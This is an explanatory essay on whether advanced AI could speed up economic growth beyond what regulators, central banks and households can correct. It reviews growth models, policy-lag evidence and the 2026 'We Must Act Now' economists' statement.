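# Rapid economic change and loss of control over markets under advanced AI: arguments and historical analogies

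## What would it mean to lose control of an economy?

Some economists and AI researchers think that advanced AI could change an economy faster than its laws, regulators, central banks and households can adapt. Advanced AI here means AI that can do most paid cognitive work at a competitive cost. On 13 July 2026 more than 200 of these researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now", which Axios printed in full in *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that the economy could change more than it did in the Industrial Revolution, and in far less time. They name large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to work out the economics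 and build institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

Four economists organised the statement: Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of Toronto, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Korinek is on leave to run an economics team at Anthropic, an AI developer (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*). Within days, nearly 2,000 people had signed, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right. Axios attributed this breadth to the statement's "tight and vague" wording, which seems fair, since signing commits nobody to a growth forecast. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate known for doubting large claims about AI and productivity, also signed. He told Guggenheim (2026, *AI & Tech Brief*) that he thinks 10% job displacement within a decade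 is likely. That would be a serious upheaval, but far smaller than in the fastest scenarios.

In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's press release *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek said that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, but AI "may give us only a few years". Korinek has also warned that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years, according to Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026). That warning depends on growth models in which AI speeds up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

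John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution complained that policymakers were being told to act "before they have any idea what they're doing", and he was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. His complaint raises the question of what sort of control anyone has over an economy in the first place, which the statement leaves open.

Nobody commands a market economy. Hayek (1945) illustrated this in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* with the example of tin. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, its price rises. People who use tin then use less of it, and some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn. Tens of thousands of people adjust "without an order being issued", and hardly any of them know why tin became scarcer. Hayek thought no central board could do the same job, because the knowledge it would need is scattered among all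 those people and much of it never enters any statistic.

Control is therefore more usefully defined as people's ability to correct the economy when it heads somewhere they do not want, since it cannot mean command. Price changes make some of these corrections without anyone directing them, as in the tin example. Legislators can make others through laws and taxes, and central banks through interest rates, which make borrowing more or less expensive. Workers can also strike, and customers can take their money elsewhere.

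People disagree about how much weight each of these should bear. Cochrane distrusts pre-emptive steering by governments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement, called for "collective, democratic choices" in place of letting market forces play out, as reported in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). A definition that counted only the government's tools, or only the market's, would decide that quarrel in advance, so it is better to count them all. (Strikes and consumer choice have a peculiarity that matters later: a strike works because production stops without the strikers, and customers have a say because they have money, which most of them earn by working.)

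### Three different losses

People who talk about losing control of the economy may have any of three things in mind.

Loss of supervision happens when events in a market finish before anyone able to stop them can act. For example, the owner of an online shop might let software set the prices. If a fault cut every price to a penny at two in the morning, other traders' software could buy the entire stock within minutes, hours before the owner woke at seven.

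Loss of policy control means that taxes, interest rates and rules no longer bring the economy near policymakers' goals. For example, a city might limit traffic by limiting taxi licences. If most rides then move to an app whose drivers need no licence, the council can still issue licences, but its decisions have little effect on the number of cars for hire.

People lose influence over an economy when what it produces depends less and less on what they want. A small town's shops stock what the townspeople like because they have wages to spend. Suppose the main employer automates its plant completely and sells only to other automated firms. The townspeople lose their wages, the shops close, and the plant no longer has workers who could go on strike.

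Each of these can happen without the others. After the penny sale, a court may still cancel the orders, and the shop still sells things people want, so only supervision has failed. The taxi council loses control publicly, over years, while passengers probably get more of what they want than before. A finance ministry could keep inflation and public debt on target while a growing share of national output consisted of chips, power stations and robots that automated firms sold to each other.

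Speed matters differently for each of the three. Supervision fails when people lag behind markets by seconds or hours. Policy control is at risk when institutions lag behind the economy by months or years. Human influence could decline slowly, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI. Korinek's contrast between decades and a few years is therefore most relevant to policy control.

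Citizens could lose control of an economy even if every AI system in it worked as its owner intended. In AI safety, "loss of control" usually means something different, that AI systems escape human control, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it that way.

### Output, wages and tasks

Much of the argument depends on a few economic terms. Output is the value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. Productivity usually means output per hour of work. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work; the rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and firms. Automation moves a task from people to machines.

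That last definition is about tasks, and a job is normally a bundle of tasks. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) describes a warehouse where mobile robots take over carrying goods around the building while people still pick, pack and sort out exceptions, so the job of warehouse worker remains but with a different mix of tasks.

Some invented numbers show what this can do. Say the warehouse earns 1,000 a day after paying for its materials and power, and employs ten people at 60 a day each. Wages come to 600, a labour share of 60%. With robots doing the carrying, seven people can handle the same volume. Output per worker rises from 100 to about 143, wages fall to 420, and the labour share drops to 42%. Now let business grow until the warehouse needs all ten people again. It earns about 1,430, pays 600 in wages, and the labour share is still 42%. Employment is back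 where it started and so is everybody's pay, yet a considerably larger part of the income goes to the owner of the robots. (It could have gone otherwise. Had the workers bargained for higher pay, or had competition pushed down the warehouse's charges, some of the gain would have reached them or the customers.)

The employment figures would have shown a dip and a recovery. Liu makes the same point about official statistics, which generally record whether people have jobs but miss changes in the work they do. The labour share matters for control because it is a rough gauge of how much production and spending still depend on people who work for a living. Shifts between tasks matter too, because they are hard to see and governments may respond to them late.

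### How long a correction takes

The policy lag is the time between the start of a problem and the effect of the measure taken against it. *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (Friedman, 1948) divides it into three parts: the time until the need for action is recognised, the time from recognition to action, and the time from action to its effects.

Economic trouble takes time to notice. In an ordinary downturn, statistics take some months to show trouble clearly and a few more to confirm a recession, according to OpenStax's *Practical Problems with Discretionary Fiscal Policy*. With AI, economists have not yet agreed on what to measure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, had compared five measures of how "exposed" a job is to AI. The measures differed most for jobs commonly considered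 at risk, such as telemarketers and tax preparers. Lichtenberg also described a dashboard covering 4.6 million workers, which Brynjolfsson built with the payroll company ADP. It showed that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was shrinking by more than 4% a year while the labour market as a whole looked calm. Determining whether AI caused that decline takes more time.

How quickly a decision is made depends on who makes it. The committee that sets American interest rates meets eight times a year, according to Lumen Learning's *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective*, whereas a tax change has to pass through a legislature. The measure then has to take effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and under the amended timetable Liu gives, the main duties for high-risk AI systems apply from December 2027 for some systems and August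 2028 for others. That is roughly seven years, not counting any time before the proposal.

Late action can be worse than none. Friedman worried that a stimulus designed for a slump might arrive when the recovery was already under way, making policy "an additional random disturbance". A Macmillan economics textbook compares policymakers to a novice ship's pilot who steers too far, notices, and then steers too far the other way. Friedman preferred arrangements that need no decision. When incomes fall, tax receipts fall and unemployment payments rise under rules already in force, so no time is lost noticing the problem. These arrangements work well for problems that somebody has foreseen, but poorly for a kind of problem that no existing rule covers.

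The US Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that 58 significant workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 by OSHA, the responsible federal agency, took an average of 93 months, or nearly eight years, with a range of 15 months to about 19 years. These figures cover only the time from when the agency publicly began work to the final rule, so the full policy lag was longer. However, EHS Today's *GAO Chief* reported that OSHA takes 50% longer than its environmental counterpart. Allowing for both points, eight years is a plausible rough estimate of the time from problem to enforcement for a new safety rule, though the time varies widely.

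If the economy grows at an annual rate *g* during the eight years before the rule takes effect, its output grows by a factor of (1 + *g*)⁸ over that period. Its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after eight years | Time needed to grow 1.17-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.17-fold | 8 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.1-fold | 20 months |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 8.2-fold | 7 months |
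| 100% | 1 year | 256-fold | 12 weeks |

At 2% growth, a familiar rate for a rich country, the economy is 17% larger by the time the rule takes effect than the one regulators had in mind. At 30%, it is eight times as large. The last column gives the time regulators would have to finish the same job before the economy grew by more than 17%. Confirming an ordinary recession can take about seven months, and the interest-rate committee meets once or twice in twelve weeks.

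Shortening the lag helps a good deal. Congress or the courts had set time frames for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took about 55 months on average. An economy growing at 30% a year expands 3.3-fold in that time. One that doubles every year expands 24-fold, which is still large but about a tenth of the 256-fold expansion.

The size of an economy is only a rough proxy for the kind of change that rules have to keep up with, and can overstate or understate it. An economy could grow eightfold largely by doing more of what it already does, and some existing rules would still work. OSHA's requirement that heavy machinery cannot be switched on while someone is cleaning it applies however many machines there are, and revenue from an income tax set as a percentage grows with incomes. But the warehouse changed who gets the income while its output, at first, did not grow at all, and a country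 full of such warehouses could badly need new rules even if its economy grew only 2% a year. Things that AI makes nearly free would also add little to measured output, however much they changed people's lives.

Existing law can sometimes cover a hazard before regulators write a specific rule for it. American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. In 2009, OSHA used this duty against a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death, even though it had no standard on crowds.

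## How could AI make the economy grow several times faster?

For most of human history, the world economy took centuries or longer to double. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) took 54 estimates of world output going back two million years and found that three "growth modes", each with a steady growth rate, fit them well. While people lived by foraging, output doubled about every 224,000 years. The doubling time fell to 909 years with farming and to 6.3 years with industry. Each new mode grew more than a hundred times as fast as the one before it.

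Hanson then estimated that if the doubling time shrank again by one of the factors seen in the past, it would fall to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He thought this change could arrive within a century. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote more cautiously that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

The figure in weeks deserves little trust. It extrapolates from two jumps in human history and an earlier one in the growth of animal brains. No one has observed the 6.3-year doubling time either. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years, and his formula treats industry as a mode that is still arriving. He also tried a simpler formula that just adds the modes together, which puts the next doubling time anywhere from under three weeks to four years. He tested both formulas by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The simpler one predicted that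 output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred formula, which gives the doubling time in weeks, predicted 22-fold.

The data are a bigger problem. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, examined a related claim by the economist Michael Kremer, that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of agriculture until the twentieth century. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Hanson's output series for the farming age has the same weakness because it rests on the same population estimates. One reader who otherwise disagreed with Garfinkel accepted that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population of AD 1 could erase the apparent speed-up between then and 1500. The actual errors could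 easily be larger.

David Roodman, who had fitted his own model of accelerating growth to the historical record, replied to Garfinkel that Kremer's claim is stricter than necessary. Growth is explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, whenever a bigger economy grows faster, even if the growth rate rises less than in proportion to output. He estimates that the growth rate has risen roughly with output to the power of 0.55. But he conceded that the data are so bad that sophisticated statistics may not help much, and that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, all of which could already be over.

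This leaves one large speed-up that nobody disputes, the one around the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky writes in *A note on historical economic growth* (Cold Takes) that it could be the latest part of a continuous acceleration or the start of a new growth mode, and in the second case one may wonder whether another mode could follow. So the growth rate can change, but we can't tell from history whether AI would change it without also identifying a mechanism.

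### Machines that can build more machines

The simplest mechanism needs no inventions beyond AI and capable robots. A firm can turn its output into more machines but not into more workers. If robots carry goods in a warehouse and people pack them, the owner could buy twice as many robots, but they would soon be idle, waiting for the packers. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) starts its review of growth models from this asymmetry. Savings add to the stock of machinery every year while the workforce hardly changes, so the workforce ends up limiting output. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Between machines and workers it is currently 1 or lower, which means that if only machines are added, each one raises output by less than the one before.

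Machines that could do all the work would remove that limit. Suppose, for illustration, that robots worth 100 produce 50 of output a year. Their owners reinvest 40% of that output, or 20, in more robots, while robots worth 5 wear out. A year later there are robots worth 115, producing 57.5. This economy grows 15% a year and doubles about every five years for as long as the owners keep reinvesting at that rate, even without further inventions. If the robots needed human workers and the workforce were fixed, most of the additional robots would have nobody to work with.

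A rate of 15% is high but constant. Growth becomes explosive if engineers also keep improving the robots, so that each one produces more every year.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone would raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. The labour share would fall towards zero, though wages themselves could rise or fall. They add that this does not depend on a sudden leap in AI. Once somebody knows how to build a machine that can do all the work, however expensive it is, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. (This argument gives no date, and "eventually" could be a very long time.)

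Robots also need land, ore and energy, and nobody can manufacture land. Trammell and Korinek therefore consider a case in which land receives a fixed 5% of income, roughly the upper end of what natural resources earn today. Long-run growth then equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can produce. Machines earn about a third of income today, so the other two thirds go to such inputs, mainly labour. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth is 1% divided by two thirds, or 1.5%. After full automation, land is the only input nobody can produce, and growth is 1% divided by 0.05, or 20%. Land scarcity stops the growth rate from rising forever, but the rate still settles at about thirteen times its old level.

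This also answers part of a criticism in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, which notes that accumulation models depend on an exact condition. If doubling all the machines exactly doubles output, growth never slows, but if output rises even slightly less than that, diminishing returns set in and growth from accumulation alone eventually stops. This is correct, and it rules out growing forever just by adding robots. But regulators could still have to cope with very fast growth long before it stops. If a 1% increase in robots raises output by only 0.95% in the robot economy above, growth starts at 15% a year, is still nearly 13% when the stock of robots is ten times as large, and is about 9% when it is a thousand times as large.

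### How quickly could robots and factories multiply?

The result in the invented example depended on the assumption that robots worth 100 produce 50 a year. Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, tried to replace such guesses with data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

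For every industry, the tables give the materials and equipment needed for a dollar of output, and other statistics show how fast equipment wears out. In outline, Binder replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, assumes that nobody consumes anything, and looks for the mix of industries in which all of them can expand at the same rate using only what they supply to each other. For example, an industrial complex worth $100 million might make $75 million of goods a year beyond the materials it uses up. If $15 million of that replaces worn-out equipment, $60 million is left for expansion, and the complex is 60% larger a year later. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the highest such rate for an economy with many industries.

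Binder's answer is that output could double roughly every year. His technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), adds one complication after another. It gives growth rates, which convert into these doubling times:

| Included in the calculation | Factories run as they are today | Factories run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Also the cost of robots and chips | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
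| Also costlier mining and energy | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Also construction delays | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Also consumption by households | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

These times are so short mainly because of reinvestment. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. They have good reason not to invest more, because without additional workers most additional factories would stand empty. Robots would supply the missing labour, and Binder expects them to be cheap. A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, day and night, pays for itself in about six weeks.

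Binder assumes that people would keep consuming. He writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months, as would the goods and services reaching people. This seems to leave out some of the drag in the table, where the last row shows doubling taking 26 months even with slightly more than half of output reinvested and factories running around the clock. The difference hardly matters for the broad conclusion, because either doubling time is less than a tenth of the 35 years that an economy growing at 2% a year needs.

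He assumes that AI can do any cognitive work at a competitive cost and can operate robots well enough to do all physical work. He keeps everything else as it was in 2017, with no new production methods, new science or self-improving AI. This makes his estimate cautious in one respect, since engineers would presumably redesign factories that no longer had to accommodate people. Because he holds technology fixed, the "explosion" in his title refers to a growth rate that is very high but constant rather than rising.

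He also measures physical output, such as tonnes of steel and kilowatt-hours, and does not estimate GDP. If machines made enormous quantities of goods, those goods would become very cheap, and their total value could grow much more slowly than their number.

Some of the supporting claims look weaker than the main claim. Binder writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. But in the technical account, that increase cuts the growth rate by about two fifths and lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18 with factories running around the clock. The cost of the necessary chips is also very uncertain, because plausible estimates of the computing power that matches a human brain span four orders of magnitude.

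Oil is another constraint. Binder expects the cheap reserves to be used up by the time the economy has grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would push the doubling time closer to two years.

The conclusion also extrapolates far beyond the data. Binder cites Wassily Leontief, who invented input-output tables and used them in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But the American economy of 1950 still resembled that of 1945. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, up from about 1% today, and construction nearly 20%, up from under 5%. The tables record how firms operate at today's proportions, and nobody has seen an economy with such different ones.

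Those proportions also explain why growth would not start at full speed. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools and hardly any autonomous robots. Binder modelled the changeover and estimates that the first doubling of total production would take several years. Electricity generation, which is slow and expensive to expand, would double in about four years and again in another two. At first, investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise, and factories might well hire more people.

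A new American workplace safety rule takes eight years to come into effect. If electricity output doubles after four years, again after six and at least once more by the eighth, as on this timetable, it will have grown at least eightfold by the time the rule takes effect. Steady growth of 30% a year would produce about the same increase, but on this timetable the first doubling would take half of the eight years. Regulators would therefore have some time in which the change was visible and still fairly small.

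Binder's technical account makes clear that his result depends on full automation being possible. If it is, he thinks most economists' growth forecasts are too low by an order of magnitude. If those forecasts turn out to be right, it will be because full automation did not happen, which he calls "a claim about technology rather than economics". This helps locate the disagreement, but it leaves out the possibility that automation stops just short of full and the few remaining tasks hold back the rest of the economy.

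### An explosion in three stages

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described a similar process a year earlier in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They divide the process into three stages and, unlike Binder, allow technology to improve as it unfolds.

At first, AI directs human workers and robots play little part, because AI gets better at cognitive work sooner than at physical work. A worker might wear a camera and receive advice on every step, while AI plans the work of the whole factory. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They multiply three guesses: a factor of 2 for bringing workers closer to the level of the best, 3 for running firms as well as the best firms, and 2 for office workers moving into manual jobs. The factors are based on actual differences between workers and between firms,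 but the assumption that AI advice could close those gaps has much less support. A top firm may owe its productivity to its location, patents or customers, which AI cannot give to every competitor.

In the next stage, robots replace human manual workers, and autonomous factories build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time at around a year and estimate it in two ways. The first uses American manufacturers' value added, which in 2022 was a little under half the value of their buildings and machines. At first sight, the machines could therefore reproduce their own value in about two years, and AI management and night shifts would shorten this. The second considers a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it earns back its price in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen that to between one and two years because new factories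 would have to be built very quickly, then shorten it again because AI would do the design and management cheaply. At the end of their appendix, they settle on "a few years, rather than months or decades".

Davidson and Hadshar credit their first method, the one they trust more, to Binder and a colleague, so their estimate of about a year is not independent support for Binder's similar figure. The agreement mainly shows that a crude version and a detailed version of one idea give similar answers.

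The main difference between the two accounts is that growth afterwards is fast in Binder's but explosive in Davidson and Hadshar's, because robots become cheaper to make as factories gain experience. If a robot takes half as much effort to build, the same factories can turn out twice as many. Davidson and Hadshar looked at how quickly costs have fallen in other industries as production grew, and they infer that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

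Their last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build things at very small scales. They suggest that the number of machines could double within days or weeks, by analogy with fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in about six weeks. These examples show that physics allows complicated things to multiply this fast, but they do very little to show whether anyone could design a machine that does so and also makes useful products. This stage has by far the least evidence of the three.

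### Research that speeds up research

AI could also raise growth by inventing things faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) noted that the world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and estimated that the cognitive labour of AI systems was growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers and total AI labour rivals the human total, the combined research effort would surge and could deliver a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

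More research effort does not bring proportionally more progress, however, because each discovery tends to need more effort than the last. Economists summarise these diminishing returns in a number, β. If β is 3, the research effort in a field has to grow three times as fast as its technology to keep progress steady. A high β means ideas quickly become harder to find.

For the economy as a whole, β is about 3. Trammell and Korinek conclude from this figure that automating research alone would not sustain even steady growth without a growing population. But β is much lower in the fields that matter most for AI. Chip efficiency doubled about every 18 months for decades, while the number of researchers working on it grew only a fifth as fast, which gives a β of 0.2. In software, the computing power needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, and the number of researchers has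 grown a little more slowly, so β is around 1 or slightly lower.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, worked out how such fields act on each other. Korinek is one of the four authors. Growth in their model becomes explosive when

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

Each *f* is the share of tasks that AI has taken over in one part of the economy: fY in the production of goods and services, fS in software research, fH in hardware research, and fA in research on everything else. The three βs measure how quickly ideas become harder to find in software, hardware and general technology. α is the share of income that goes to ordinary machines and buildings, so 1−α is the labour share before automation.

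The condition follows from a few steps. The total amount of work that AI can do depends on the efficiency of its software, the efficiency of its chips and the amount of money invested in chips. If one of these doubles, so does the amount of AI labour. Its growth rate is therefore the sum of three others:

growth of AI labour = growth of software efficiency + growth of chip efficiency + growth of capital

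Suppose the number of human workers stays the same and AI labour grows by 1%. If AI does a share fS of the tasks in software research, the effective research effort there rises by fS percent, which can support a software improvement of fS/βS percent. In the same way, chips improve by fH/βH percent and general technology by fA/βA percent.

Calculating the increase in capital takes one more step. An extra 1% of AI labour in production raises output by (1−α)fY percent, and the better general technology adds fA/βA percent. Higher output pays for more capital, which raises output again, and so on. Since a 1% increase in capital raises output by α percent, this feedback multiplies the initial increase by 1 + α + α² + …, which equals 1/(1−α). Capital therefore increases by a total of fY + fA/((1−α)βA) percent.

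The left-hand side of the condition is the sum of the software, chip and capital terms. It measures how much further AI labour results from each 1% increase in AI labour. If the sum is 0.5, a 1% increase leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, until the increases fade out at a total of 2%. If the sum is exactly 1, growth can sustain itself at a steady rate. If it is above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth is explosive.

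The numbers that matter are βS = 1, βH = 0.2 and βA = 3.1. With a labour share of 60%, the last term is fA divided by 1.86, or 0.54 × fA. (Any labour share between a half and three quarters would lead to the same rounded results.) The condition becomes

fY + fS + 5fH + 0.54fA > 1

| What AI automates | Sum if the automated share is *f* | Share needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four areas equally | 7.54*f* | 13% |
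| Software and hardware research | 6*f* | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5*f* | 20% |
| Software research only | *f* | 100% |
| Production only | *f* | 100% |
| General research only | 0.54*f* | out of reach |

Even if AI did all software research, automating that alone would only bring the sum to 1, exactly the threshold for explosive growth. Growth would become explosive if βS were slightly lower and fade if it were slightly higher, and nobody knows βS precisely enough to say which would happen.

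The row for production agrees with what both Binder, and Trammell and Korinek, found using other methods. If robots do all the work and technology stands still, the sum is 1 and growth is steady, at whatever rate robots and factories can multiply. Adding any automated research would push the sum over the threshold. The last row fits Trammell and Korinek's doubts about automating research in general while people still do the production work.

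The thresholds of 13% and 20% are low mostly because hardware research has a weight of 5, which comes from the β of 0.2 for chips. Trammell and Korinek warn that this figure holds only if the chip industry did not benefit from discoveries made elsewhere. If it did, counting only chip researchers understates the research behind better chips, and β is higher. If βH were 1, as for software, AI would have to do 28% of the tasks in all four areas, half of the tasks in software and hardware research together, or all of the tasks in hardware research alone. Chipmakers may also find the next doublings harder than past ones, which would raise the thresholds too.

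The condition doesn't show how soon growth would speed up, either. If the sum is only just above 1, the growth rate rises so slowly that generations might pass before anyone noticed. Davidson and colleagues therefore also ran a simulation, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. In the condition, software contributes 1 and the other three areas together contribute 0.05 × 6.54, or about 0.33, so the sum is 1.33, well above the threshold of 1. Within six years, the simulated economy reached a "singularity", meaning that its output became infinite.

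No real economy can do that. A better reading is that, under these assumptions, growth would keep speeding up until, within a few years, it hit some limit that the model leaves out. The six years also begin only once AI does all software research.

Figures from Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how close AI progress is to accelerating without additional people or computing power. They track AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. For progress to accelerate in this way, each one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising. They also note that AI could become very good at improving AI software while its ability to do other paid work improved much more slowly. Research at AI companies could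 then speed up a great deal before the rest of the economy did.

The six-year result also comes from a baseline without bottlenecks, which may be its most important simplification. The baseline treats 1% more AI labour as *f* percent more effective work, which assumes that plenty of one task can partly make up for a shortage of another. If AI does 5% of the tasks in a sector and AI labour becomes a thousand times as abundant, the sector's effective labour rises by about 41%, although people still do the other 95% at their old pace. If those remaining tasks are weak links, meaning that they limit production however abundant everything else becomes, the gain would be far smaller. Davidson and colleagues report that their result still holds with bottlenecks as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

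## What could keep growth slow even if AI is very capable?

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes the most detailed case that weak links could hold back a whole economy. It models production as a long list of necessary tasks. Either a machine or a person can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is below 1, so any task can become a weak link.

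Charles Jones illustrates the idea with the space shuttle Challenger, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The shuttle exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal stiffened in the cold and leaked, and better computers on board would not have prevented the explosion.

### What free software would be worth

In Jones and Tonetti's model, total output Y depends on the amount Yᵢ of each task:

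Y^((σ−1)/σ) = sum of αᵢ × Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)

The weights αᵢ reflect how important the tasks are. Because σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so if a task becomes unlimited, its term in the sum shrinks to zero. In a competitive market, each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of total costs. Making tasks with a cost share of *s* free therefore removes a fraction *s* of the sum, and solving for output gives

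output after ÷ output before = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs (σ) is 0.3, the baseline in the March 2026 draft, unlimited free software would raise GDP by 0.9%. If σ is 0.5, it would still raise GDP by only 2%.

According to Conversable Economist, Jones also calculated that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he took to be half of the economy's inputs. For half the economy, the formula gives 19% only if σ is 0.2, which is the value in the newest version of the model, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). In the March draft, Jones and Tonetti used a σ of 0.3 and assumed that cognitive labour earns a third of GDP, which also gives 19% (they wrote 18%). Mixing the two sets of assumptions gives anything from 11% to 35%.

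| σ | Software free (2% of GDP) | A third of GDP free | Half of GDP free | Half free, and all freed inputs move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | +19% | +138% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | +35% | +169% |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | +100% | +300% |

The last column matters more than the choice of σ. The formula assumes that nothing else changes, so an accountant whose work AI now does for free stops producing anything. If all the freed people and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were equally useful there, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1−s). That overstates the gain, since few accountants would be good electricians in their first year. But most would still produce something, so with σ at 0.2 the gain should be between 19% and 138%. Spread over ten years, a 19% gain adds less than 2 percentage points to annual growth, and a 138% gain adds about 9.

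There is decent evidence that σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and newer studies with values from 0.4 to 0.7. In their model, σ can be no higher than that elasticity. They also found that the share of business income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the dot-com years and then fell to 3.0%, although computing power kept growing enormously. If computers could easily have replaced other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on them.

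However, this evidence comes from computers that needed people to tell them what to do. Jones himself points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. An AI system that could make that decision well would remove the weak link that held computers back.

### What automation did after 1950

Jones and Tonetti also estimated how much American productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 depended on automating new tasks. They imagined that firms had automated nothing further after 1950, while machines went on improving at the pace they actually did. By their estimate, 87% of the growth would have disappeared. (They measure total factor productivity, the part of growth that additional workers and machines do not explain.)

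Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. If machines had kept doing a fixed set of tasks, that advantage would soon have stopped mattering, because those tasks would have become so cheap that they made up hardly any of total costs. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, but it actually reached 42%.

The percentage is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks and estimate how far automation had gone at different dates, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage over people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. The result also differs between versions. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti wrote that essentially all productivity growth would have disappeared, while the notes to a February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation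 and Future AI* (2026), attribute "around half" of past growth to automation. It seems safe to say only that a large part of growth came from giving machines new tasks.

People who expect fast growth can draw on that conclusion as much as sceptics can. If growth comes from giving machines new tasks, AI that takes over tasks faster than earlier machines did should raise growth.

### Two simulated futures

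Jones and Tonetti used these estimates to simulate the future under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. In both simulations, automation produces more ideas and ideas produce more automation, so growth speeds up.

If machines keep improving as they have across American business since 1950, growth would rise from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 would be 13% higher than with steady growth, or 15% higher in newer figures that Jones presented in May 2026. Growth would eventually settle at 19% a year, but the transition would be so slow that regulators who can cope with today's economy could probably cope with this one for a long time.

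If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040 (13% in the May figures). Income becomes infinite just before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. Infinite income is again a sign that growth would run into some limit outside the model.

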